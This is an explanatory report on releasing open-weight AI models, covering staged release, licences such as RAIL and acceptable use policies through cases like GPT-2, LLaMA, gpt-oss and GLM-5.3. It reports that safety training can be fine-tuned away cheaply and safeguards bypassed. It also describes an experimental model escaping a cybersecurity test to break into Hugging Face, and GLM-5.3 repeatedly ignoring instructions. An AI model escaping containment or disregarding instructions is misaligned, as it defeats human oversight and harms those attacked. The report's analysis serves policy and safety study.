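# Licences, Staged Release and Acceptable Use Policies for Open AI Models

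## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They set how the model prioritises different parts of its input (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and so determine what it produces. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published models this way and cannot take them back. Developers therefore try to limit the legal and ethical risks by releasing a model in steps, attaching a licence that restricts its use, or publishing a policy that lists prohibited uses.

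The usual alternative to publication is hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and customers use it through an app such as ChatGPT or connect their own software to it through a programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. They range from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models released with their weights, training data and code and no restriction on use. From the fifth level upwards, the developer releases the weights. People often call all these models "open source", although most such releases omit the training data and code, and the proper use of the term is disputed.

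Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and a criminal might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests. The result is called a derivative, as is a model made by merging two models or compressing one. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), which turns text into speech, is a derivative of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba published. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the derivative then stays on the provider's computers.

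### The same fraud on a hosted and a downloaded model

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a provider responded to fraud on a hosted model. Acting on a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia. The scammers used the model to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to their targets, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. Their own messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared identifying signals with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

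If the group had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on a machine in its own office, the developer would have had no account to ban and no messages to read.

| What the provider may want to do | Model on the provider's computers | Weights on the customer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Search its logs for patterns across accounts | Nothing: no record of use reaches the provider |
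| Refuse | Block requests with filters, or train the model to decline them | Ship the model with safeguards, which the customer can remove |
| Patch | Change the model once, for every user | Publish a new version, which the customer can ignore |
| Suspend | Close the account or withdraw the model | Stop offering downloads; the customer's copy still runs |

Refusals are the safeguard most people have met, and they are weak once a model's weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters outside the model are trivial to switch off, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards inside any model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. A scammer may not need to do this, though, because a request to translate a flirtatious message looks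 harmless on its own. The pattern across many conversations and accounts reveals the fraud, and only whoever runs the model can see that pattern.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can adapt and share the model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, mentions combining the model with others, quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), building it into a program that acts on its own, and passing the result on.

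Many people run models themselves. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of internet scanning by that security company and another, Censys. They found 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running models through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. We can infer little from this count about how many of the owners do anything wrong. But the researchers warned in a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) that criminals could commandeer such machines to send spam and write phishing messages. A fraudster who did this would need neither an account nor a computer of his own to run a model.

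The contrast has limits. OpenAI had every message in its logs, but its investigation still began with a tip from another company. A ban may also achieve little against a group that has alternatives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people who abuse AI may use different models at different points in an operation. Many people also use open-weight models through a commercial host instead of downloading them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out that a company that runs models for others can monitor use much as an app maker can. Publication therefore moves control over the model's use from the developer to whoever runs it, and that control is lost only when the fraudsters run the model themselves. WhatsApp can act on the scammers' accounts in either case.

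### Why publication cannot be reversed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

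People can copy a model within hours of its release, so a developer has little time to recall it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. The news site 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Microsoft also published a text-to-speech model called VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, then announced on 5 September that it had removed the code because people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Community members had made a backup the day before the announcement, according to the timeline in a surviving copy on GitHub (2025). In 2026 anyone could still download the larger version of the model from the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

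Bans by platforms that distribute models face the same difficulty. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models that reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media found that Civitai users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, the main platform for open models.

Removing published weights still makes copies harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop people who already have the file or know where to ask for it. A flaw in a base model also passes into whatever others build on it, and each builder must decide separately whether to adopt a fix.

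Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe publication as one-way, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The main argument for staged release is that waiting preserves the developer's choice, though it also disadvantages everyone who would have used the model in the meantime.

### What open weights make possible

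Users want most of the features that worry developers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights, taken from earlier work: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and the developer's inability to monitor use.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. It was later found to be an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test, according to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2,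 a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company during this analysis. Hugging Face said that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This is only one case, but it shows that a task hosted models refuse can also involve data that needs to stay private.

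Publishing weights also helps researchers. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights, which no API supplies. Outside auditors can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model with the tools an adversary would use. With DeepSeek's R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the most capable ones. Someone is more likely to find a flaw when more people examine a model, though this is not certain, and researchers cannot repeat the training without the training data.

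Published weights also let more developers compete. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies and almost no universities can pay. With published weights, others can start from the finished model and adapt it, for instance to languages that large providers neglect. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Holding a copy also protects users against losing a service, because a downloaded model keeps working when access to a hosted one is restricted. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, access to that hosted model remained restricted for about two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported.

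How these benefits compare with the risks depends on the model. Risk is usually measured as marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technology. This measure makes sense for a single release but can mislead over a series of them, since many small increases may add up to a large one.

### Legal and ethical risks

The most obvious legal risk is that someone uses the model to break the law, for example to commit fraud or to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tool for making such imagery.

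A victim who cannot find the offender may try to sue someone else, most obviously the developer, but it is uncertain whether the claim would succeed. By the time harm occurs, one company may have trained the model, a second fine-tuned it, a third hosted the result and a fourth built an app on it, often in different countries. Partnership on AI calls these parties the provider, the adapter, the hosting service and the application developer, and warns that there can be gaps in responsibility between them.

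People who make derivative models may breach the terms of whatever they built on. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, saying that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of separate software it was built on. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, so upstream terms may have an effect only when someone chooses to invoke them.

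Ethical risks remain even where no law applies. In its notice about VibeVoice, Microsoft objected to uses that departed from its intent but did not allege that any were illegal. Harm can also occur without bad intent. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A business could weaken the safeguards of its own customer-service model this way without noticing.

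Unequal access is an ethical problem whether or not a model's weights are published. Providers of hosted models choose whom to trust with special access, and Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that it is much harder to get for academics who study attacks than for those who study defence. Publishing the weights ends the provider's control over access, but the largest models still require hardware and expertise that some attackers, and presumably some universities, lack.

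### Four documents and whom they can bind

Four kinds of document set out how people may or should use a model, and readers often confuse them.

A licence is permission from whoever holds rights in the model to copy, change or share it, on stated conditions. It is distributed with the weights, so it is the only one of the four meant to reach people the developer has never dealt with. The conditions may be minimal. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as Forkast reported, and that licence allows any use, so a gang that commits fraud with the model breaks the criminal law but does not breach the licence.

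Terms of service are a contract between a company that runs a service and the person who uses it. A provider normally relies on them to close an account. A platform such as Hugging Face can also take down an upload under its terms, but those terms do not apply to copies of the file on other sites.

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of prohibited uses. It has legal force only when a licence or terms of service incorporate it, so the same list may bind customers of the developer's hosted service but not people who downloaded the model's weights.

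A model card describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The notes that accompany VibeVoice similarly state that the model is "intended for research and development purposes only". A statement like this informs careful users, but nobody is obliged to follow it unless a contract or licence requires them to.

| Document | Whom it can bind | The fraudster with a downloaded copy |
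|---|---|---|
| Licence | Those who take the weights under it | In breach only if the licence forbids fraud |
| Terms of service | The account holder and the company running the service | Outside them, if he has no account |
| Acceptable use policy | Those who accepted a contract or licence that incorporates it | In breach only if his licence incorporates it |
| Model card | Nobody, on its own | Free to ignore it |

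The people who lost money to the fraud did not accept any of these documents. A contract ordinarily gives rights only to its parties, so victims will usually have to rely on the general law.

Staged release, licences and use policies can therefore be judged by whether they let people find problems before access widens, while the developer can still change course, and whether they give the developer, a victim, a public authority or anyone else a remedy after harm has occurred. Microsoft had a suitable check for WizardLM 2 but published the model before running it. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could at least close the scammers' accounts, but doing so did not return anyone's money.

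## Staged release and what each step can reveal

In a staged release, a developer expands access to a model in steps, either to more people or to more of the model, and decides before each step whether to go ahead. That decision distinguishes a staged release from a launch schedule. Such a decision would have kept Microsoft from publishing WizardLM 2 before anyone had run its toxicity test.

### Four ways to divide a release

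A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to chosen outsiders, then to people who apply, and finally to everyone. Anthropic did part of this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could build working software attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, says the company first gave the model to trusted organisations that defend critical software. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

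A developer can also release a model in parts, starting with a paper, then hosted access, then the weights. Readers of the paper can judge the method, users of the hosted model can look for harmful answers, and people with the weights can change the model itself. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a plan issued by the American company Thinking Machines in July 2026, recommends adding hosted fine-tuning between hosted access and the release of the weights. Customers can push a model further towards misuse by fine-tuning it than by prompting it, and the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

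Some developers publish a small version of a model before the large one. People can learn about the large model from the small one if the small one behaves like a weaker copy, but they will be misled if the large model has abilities that the small one lacks entirely. Other developers announce a model and wait before publishing the weights. The delay reveals nothing by itself, so its value depends on what testers and defenders do in that time.

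Irene Solaiman, who had earlier led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, arranged these options along a line in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the line as running from fully closed models, through gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights, to fully open models. Each position trades some control for some openness. Listing staged release as a single position is slightly confusing, because a developer who stages a release moves along the line and may stop anywhere on it.

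### Rules for choosing the next step

Solaiman's gradient describes the release options but gives no rule for choosing one for a given model. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to supply that rule. Tse and colleagues, of Z.ai and the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sort models into three zones.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for a derivative that someone has fine-tuned to cause harm |
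| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by offering hosted access while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The developer places a model in a zone by weighing where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced team could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and the developer cannot intervene. Their rule also allows a model to move from yellow to green without any change to its weights if defences have improved. But they ask for an overall judgement and set no numerical test, so a developer who wants to publish has plenty of room to decide that the rule allows it.

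*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain, sorts models into three tiers: learning, research and development, and frontier work. A model's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record each indicate a tier, and the highest of these applies. Learning models can have open weights, but frontier models never can, so a staged release of a frontier model would end at hosted access for vetted organisations. Thinking Machines takes nearly the opposite view and proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. It also accepts that new evidence may later justify opening a model it holds back today.

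*Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) suggests, as a compromise, restricting downloads of powerful models of scientific value to researchers with verified credentials, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank already do with sensitive records. A more cautious option is a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers can experiment with a model without downloading it.

### The argument for releasing in steps

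The case for staged release as a way of finding problems rests on five premises:

1. Early steps expose the risks of later ones.
2. The findings arrive before the next step.
3. The developer will stop or change the model if the findings are bad.
4. The gate holds, meaning that nobody outside the approved group gets the model early.
5. No rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

If any of these fails, a developer can go through every step and still release a dangerous model, or withhold one that people can get elsewhere.

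Staged release also gives defenders time to repair their systems, which can justify the delay even if testers find nothing new. Thinking Machines compares this to the custom in computer security of telling a software maker about a flaw privately, so that it can issue a fix before the flaw becomes public. This argument requires only that the access restrictions work and that no equivalent model is available elsewhere.

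Both arguments are weaker when a model adds little to what people can already download. Most releases add little, and the drawbacks of staging each one would outweigh what developers would learn.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper about the full model but released the weights of only the smallest version. In the table below, parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.

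| Date in 2019 | Weights published | Alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper describing all four sizes |
| May | 355 million | Access to the larger versions for selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A final report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a study in which Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found news stories written by the model. On a ten-point scale, stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, those from the 774-million version 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size therefore made the text only slightly more believable, and OpenAI could see this before it published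 the full weights. Releasing the model in steps by size worked here because credibility rose gradually.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written articles in a batch of 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

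Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and found that it could produce propaganda for each. They did this before OpenAI released the full model, so the early steps did reveal a risk of the later ones. OpenAI published the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That could mean that the caution had worked or that the original fear was exaggerated, and the design of the release provided no way to tell which.

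OpenAI was also no longer the only source by then. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained from OpenAI's description using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. For the last two and a half months of the staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model when a copy was already available to download. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the episode as a sign of OpenAI's coming retreat from fully open releases, and the company did not publish another large language model's weights until 2025.

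### LLaMA: a gate that held for a week

Meta restricted access differently when it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved applications from academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

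Meta went on approving researchers through its application form, but the form no longer controlled who had the model. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. For the next generation, Llama 2, Meta stopped limiting access to approved researchers and in July 2023 offered the model to the public, including most businesses.

A provider can close an account if someone misuses hosted access, but it cannot take back weights that have leaked, so restrictions on sharing them must always hold for every recipient. As an illustration, if each of 1,000 approved researchers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the probability that nobody did so would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Careful vetting may therefore still fail once the approved group is large. This risk also weakens the comparison with medical databases in *Beyond the Binary*. A researcher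 who leaks patient records exposes the people in them, but most outsiders have no use for the data. A powerful model is useful to almost anyone, so many more people have a reason to want a copy. The sandbox avoids this problem but prevents some of the research that people want the weights for.

### Why testing a hosted model is not enough

In a hosted trial, the provider can see what people ask for, how they try to bypass safeguards and how the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI learned this way that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and it could still restore the old version.

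Testing a hosted model may not show what it is able to do, because the provider's filters may block some requests and the model has been trained to decline certain tasks. When it declines to help with an attack, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. This hardly matters while the provider runs the model, provided the refusals hold. After publication, somebody can train the refusals away, so the risk then depends on what the model is able to do. Toh and Jain cite one team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, and another that did something similar with about a hundred examples.

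Fine-tuning can also add abilities. A model's capacity for harm therefore has at least four values, in rising order:

what the filtered service does ≤ what a persistent tester can get from the model ≤ what the developer can get by fine-tuning it ≤ what anyone can ever get by fine-tuning it.

Testing the public service shows the least of what others could extract from a model, while publishing the weights exposes the most. A developer can narrow the gap by attacking its own model before release, and Tse and colleagues want testers to have full access to the weights for this purpose. Even a thorough attempt gives only a lower bound on what others could extract, because someone may later find a better method or better data, so Tse and colleagues overstate the result when they call it an upper bound.

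The strength of the attempted attack also matters. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and note that a published model reaches all of them at once. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a safeguard if a professional team has already removed it and uploaded the modified model. Testers therefore have to imitate the most capable attacker they can reasonably expect. Toh and Jain point out that a test applies only to the version tested, and that nobody has to test the versions others build from it.

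### gpt-oss: attacking the model before publishing it

OpenAI applied this idea when it returned to open weights. In the summer of 2025 it postponed a planned open-weight model, citing safety, and on 5 August it published gpt-oss in two sizes. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Acting as a well-funded attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further to perform as well as possible in biology and computer hacking. They compared the result with closed models and with open-weight models already available for download.

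The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI decided on this basis that it could release gpt-oss.

This comes much closer than a hosted trial to testing what publication exposes. OpenAI did it while it could still decide against release, and had written down its danger levels beforehand. Outside experts reviewed the method. *Beyond the Binary*, completed days before the release, welcomed the postponement as a possible precedent but pointed out that the process was voluntary and that nobody outside OpenAI supervised it. The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because Wallace and colleagues had only the training methods of 2025, and attackers can apply later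 methods to the same weights.

Thinking Machines followed a similar plan for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it published in July 2026. It gave four outside organisations early access to look for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and signs that a model might escape control. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and were comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company published the weights.

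Both companies judged their models by marginal risk, and each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Two developers that alternate releases can therefore raise the overall risk even if every model passes this test. Tse and colleagues propose that developers also periodically review the cumulative trend, though it seems unlikely that any developer would volunteer to stop releasing models.

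### GLM-5.3: two weeks between the service and the weights

Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI uses outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen the controls. WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new abilities help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks". Selected security partners were to evaluate the model first in controlled settings.

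The model card, *GLM-5.3*, supports the concern with Z.ai's own test results.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The model narrowly beat the best closed models on CyberGym but was well behind them on ExploitBench, where Anthropic's leading model scored 78.0% and OpenAI's scored 76.5%.

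Z.ai writes in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company can only have been partly surprised, because it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains that the model's skill at building attacks outgrew its skill at finding flaws, the skill the designers had wanted.

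According to the card, GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the whole improvement came from further training. This matters more for staged release because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights in June. Everyone therefore had the starting point for a model with more than twice the ExploitBench score, and no test of GLM-5.2 as published would have shown that score. Few outsiders could have repeated the training, which relied on large numbers of automatically built practice environments, but some governments and companies probably could have.

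Axios and WIRED describe a limited release to trusted partners during the two weeks. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the model was available through Z.ai's coding subscription, which cost from $18 a month. If so, the partners had little or no head start over paying customers, and Z.ai was holding back only the weights. On 27 August it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that users of the marketplace OpenRouter had been trying under the name Ox Alpha. The weights of the full model followed on 28 August, under a licence with a condition for very large hosting companies.

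*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and several Chinese security firms that worked with Z.ai on trials in which the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in other people's software, across 269 projects. This work supports the argument from preparation, because software makers can fix the flaws reported to them, but it does not show whether the model was safe to publish.

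Z.ai also said it had added filters for dangerous prompts, oversight of the model while it runs, and extra refusal training, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the refusal training carries over to downloaded copies of the model. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

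Reactions were mixed. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Concordia AI later wrote its framework together with Z.ai, so the comment comes from a source friendly to Z.ai. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, expected the low price to help defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the model another step towards the spread of these abilities, which he considered inevitable.

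The first major outside results came after the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, published an assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release, and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own results followed on 29 September and showed that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its weights private, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat this comparison. The capability findings do have independent support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in a test by the security firm Irregular, the best result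 Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI safety institute published its evaluation on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports as the main result that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model.

Z.ai may have learned all this from its partners in August and decided that the benefits were greater. But the model card contains no findings from the two weeks, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German commentary, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of good practice and write that Z.ai released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. They cite Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which could only describe the company's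 plans.

The other premises held up better. The restrictions on access seem to have worked, since the full weights appeared on the day Z.ai chose. No rival obviously undercut the delay either. In July the US and British institutes had tested Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, and found that it did not manage the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, without their safeguards, managed it on 20 tasks on average. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that month that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A developer that withholds the world's most capable model can therefore hope to gain a few months, which is much longer than two weeks.

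The hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 also slows its spread. KIberblick notes that even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and argues that an attacker with a machine able to run it could have afforded a hosted model anyway. This argument is right about the price but overlooks that a provider can close the attacker's account, which KIberblick itself mentions as the real change. The company Unsloth published compressed versions on the day the weights came out, and the model card later showed 37 compressed versions and more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

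### What makes a gate count as scrutiny

A release step counts as scrutiny only if a bad result could change what happens next and outsiders can tell whether it did. This requires criteria the developer sets beforehand, testers from outside the company, published results, and someone with the power to stop the release.

| Release | Criteria set beforehand | Outside testers | Published results | Who could stop it |
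|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None known | Four research partners | Yes | OpenAI, until others copied the model |
| LLaMA | None known for opening access further | Approved researchers, with no set task | The original paper | Meta, until the leak |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI's own danger levels | Experts who reviewed the method | Yes | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.3 | None known | Partners whom Z.ai chose | None known from the two weeks | Z.ai |

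Criteria have to be set first because almost any result can look acceptable to a company committed to a launch. Z.ai announced its publication date together with the evaluation and kept to that date. It might well have postponed again if its partners had found something terrible, but outsiders don't know what would have counted as terrible. Thinking Machines acknowledges the same gap in its plan. It has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or what should pause the process, but it promises a fuller framework.

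To find the important problems in a model whose weights will become public, outside testers need time and access to the weights, or at least to hosted fine-tuning. They also need permission to publish. If the developer picks the testers, sets their task and keeps their findings private, it gets useful advice, but the public cannot check its assurances. Full publication is sometimes unwise because a detailed account of how to misuse a model would help people do it, but a developer can leave out those details and still report the tests, the scores and the decision.

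Tse and colleagues add that developers should test a model again after any material change, including a change in the form of release. This rule would have helped in several of these cases. Under this rule, a model's good record as a hosted service would never be enough to justify publishing its weights.

In all four cases, only the developer could stop the release. Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning a model to its tier. Developers can do it quickly but without independent checks, legislators can do it with authority but slowly and coarsely, and an independent evaluation body could certify each model against published criteria. They prefer the independent body, and some governments are considering a more direct role. A common standard would also address a problem no single company can fix, which is that one developer may withhold a model while another releases a comparable one.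 *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and rated as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so without shared tests nobody could tell whether the two models differed in that risk.

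## Licences that restrict how a model is used

Unlike permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, a Responsible AI License (RAIL) grants rights but also imposes use restrictions, which forbid named uses of the model. If the Cambodian scammers had downloaded a model under a RAIL, they would have broken the licence's terms, and the developer might have had a claim against them.

### How RAIL licences began

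The RAIL Initiative was founded in 2019, according to its *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, and its first licences covered source code and finished software. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) set out the argument for these licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Companies had published ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce, and developers who worried about misuse had few options between withholding their work, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and releasing it without conditions. Software licences already limited customers to internal use or to particular countries, so Contractor and colleagues argued that a licence could also forbid kinds of behaviour. They warned that developers using such licences had to be prepared to enforce the terms in court or through arbitration.

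The idea spread in 2022 with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters built by the international research collaboration BigScience. According to the RAIL Initiative, BLOOM's licence was the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model. BigScience issued a general version of the licence on 18 August 2022. Four days later, CompVis released *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which adapted it for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

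A licence is a RAIL if it restricts use and requires everyone who passes the model on to impose at least the same restrictions. The prefix "Open" means the model is free of charge and people may share it and its derivatives on any terms that keep the restrictions. The final letter shows what the licence covers, so an OpenRAIL-M applies to a model and an OpenRAIL-S to source code.

### An OpenRAIL licence clause by clause

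The general licence from BigScience (2022) begins by allowing anyone to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the model worldwide, permanently and free of charge. This covers copyright and any of the contributors' patents that the model would otherwise infringe. Apache 2.0 grants nearly the same rights, as does MIT, in one short paragraph that does not mention patents. Under the BigScience licence, the developer claims no rights in the model's output but makes the user accountable for it.

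The definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies and any other model trained to perform similarly by using the original's weights, internal activations or output. A company could therefore create a derivative without copying any weights, by training its own model to imitate BLOOM's answers, a technique known as distillation. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have no comparable term.

An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, including breaking any law, exploiting minors, spreading false information in order to harm people, impersonating someone without consent, and giving medical advice. The Cambodian scam would have fallen under several of these. Other versions have different lists. CompVis dropped the bans on impersonation and on unlabelled machine-made content, although an image generator can obviously be used for both. BigCode, a related project for models that write code, added a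 ban on malware.

Without a clause requiring people to pass them on, the restrictions would bind only the first person to download the model. BigScience requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement they use, tell recipients about the restrictions, and give them a copy of the licence. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified versions must stay under the same terms. The comparison is only partly right, because a RAIL derivative can be a paid product with secret code as long as the restrictions remain. Unlike BigScience, BigCode lets people substitute a similar list of restrictions that achieves the same purpose.

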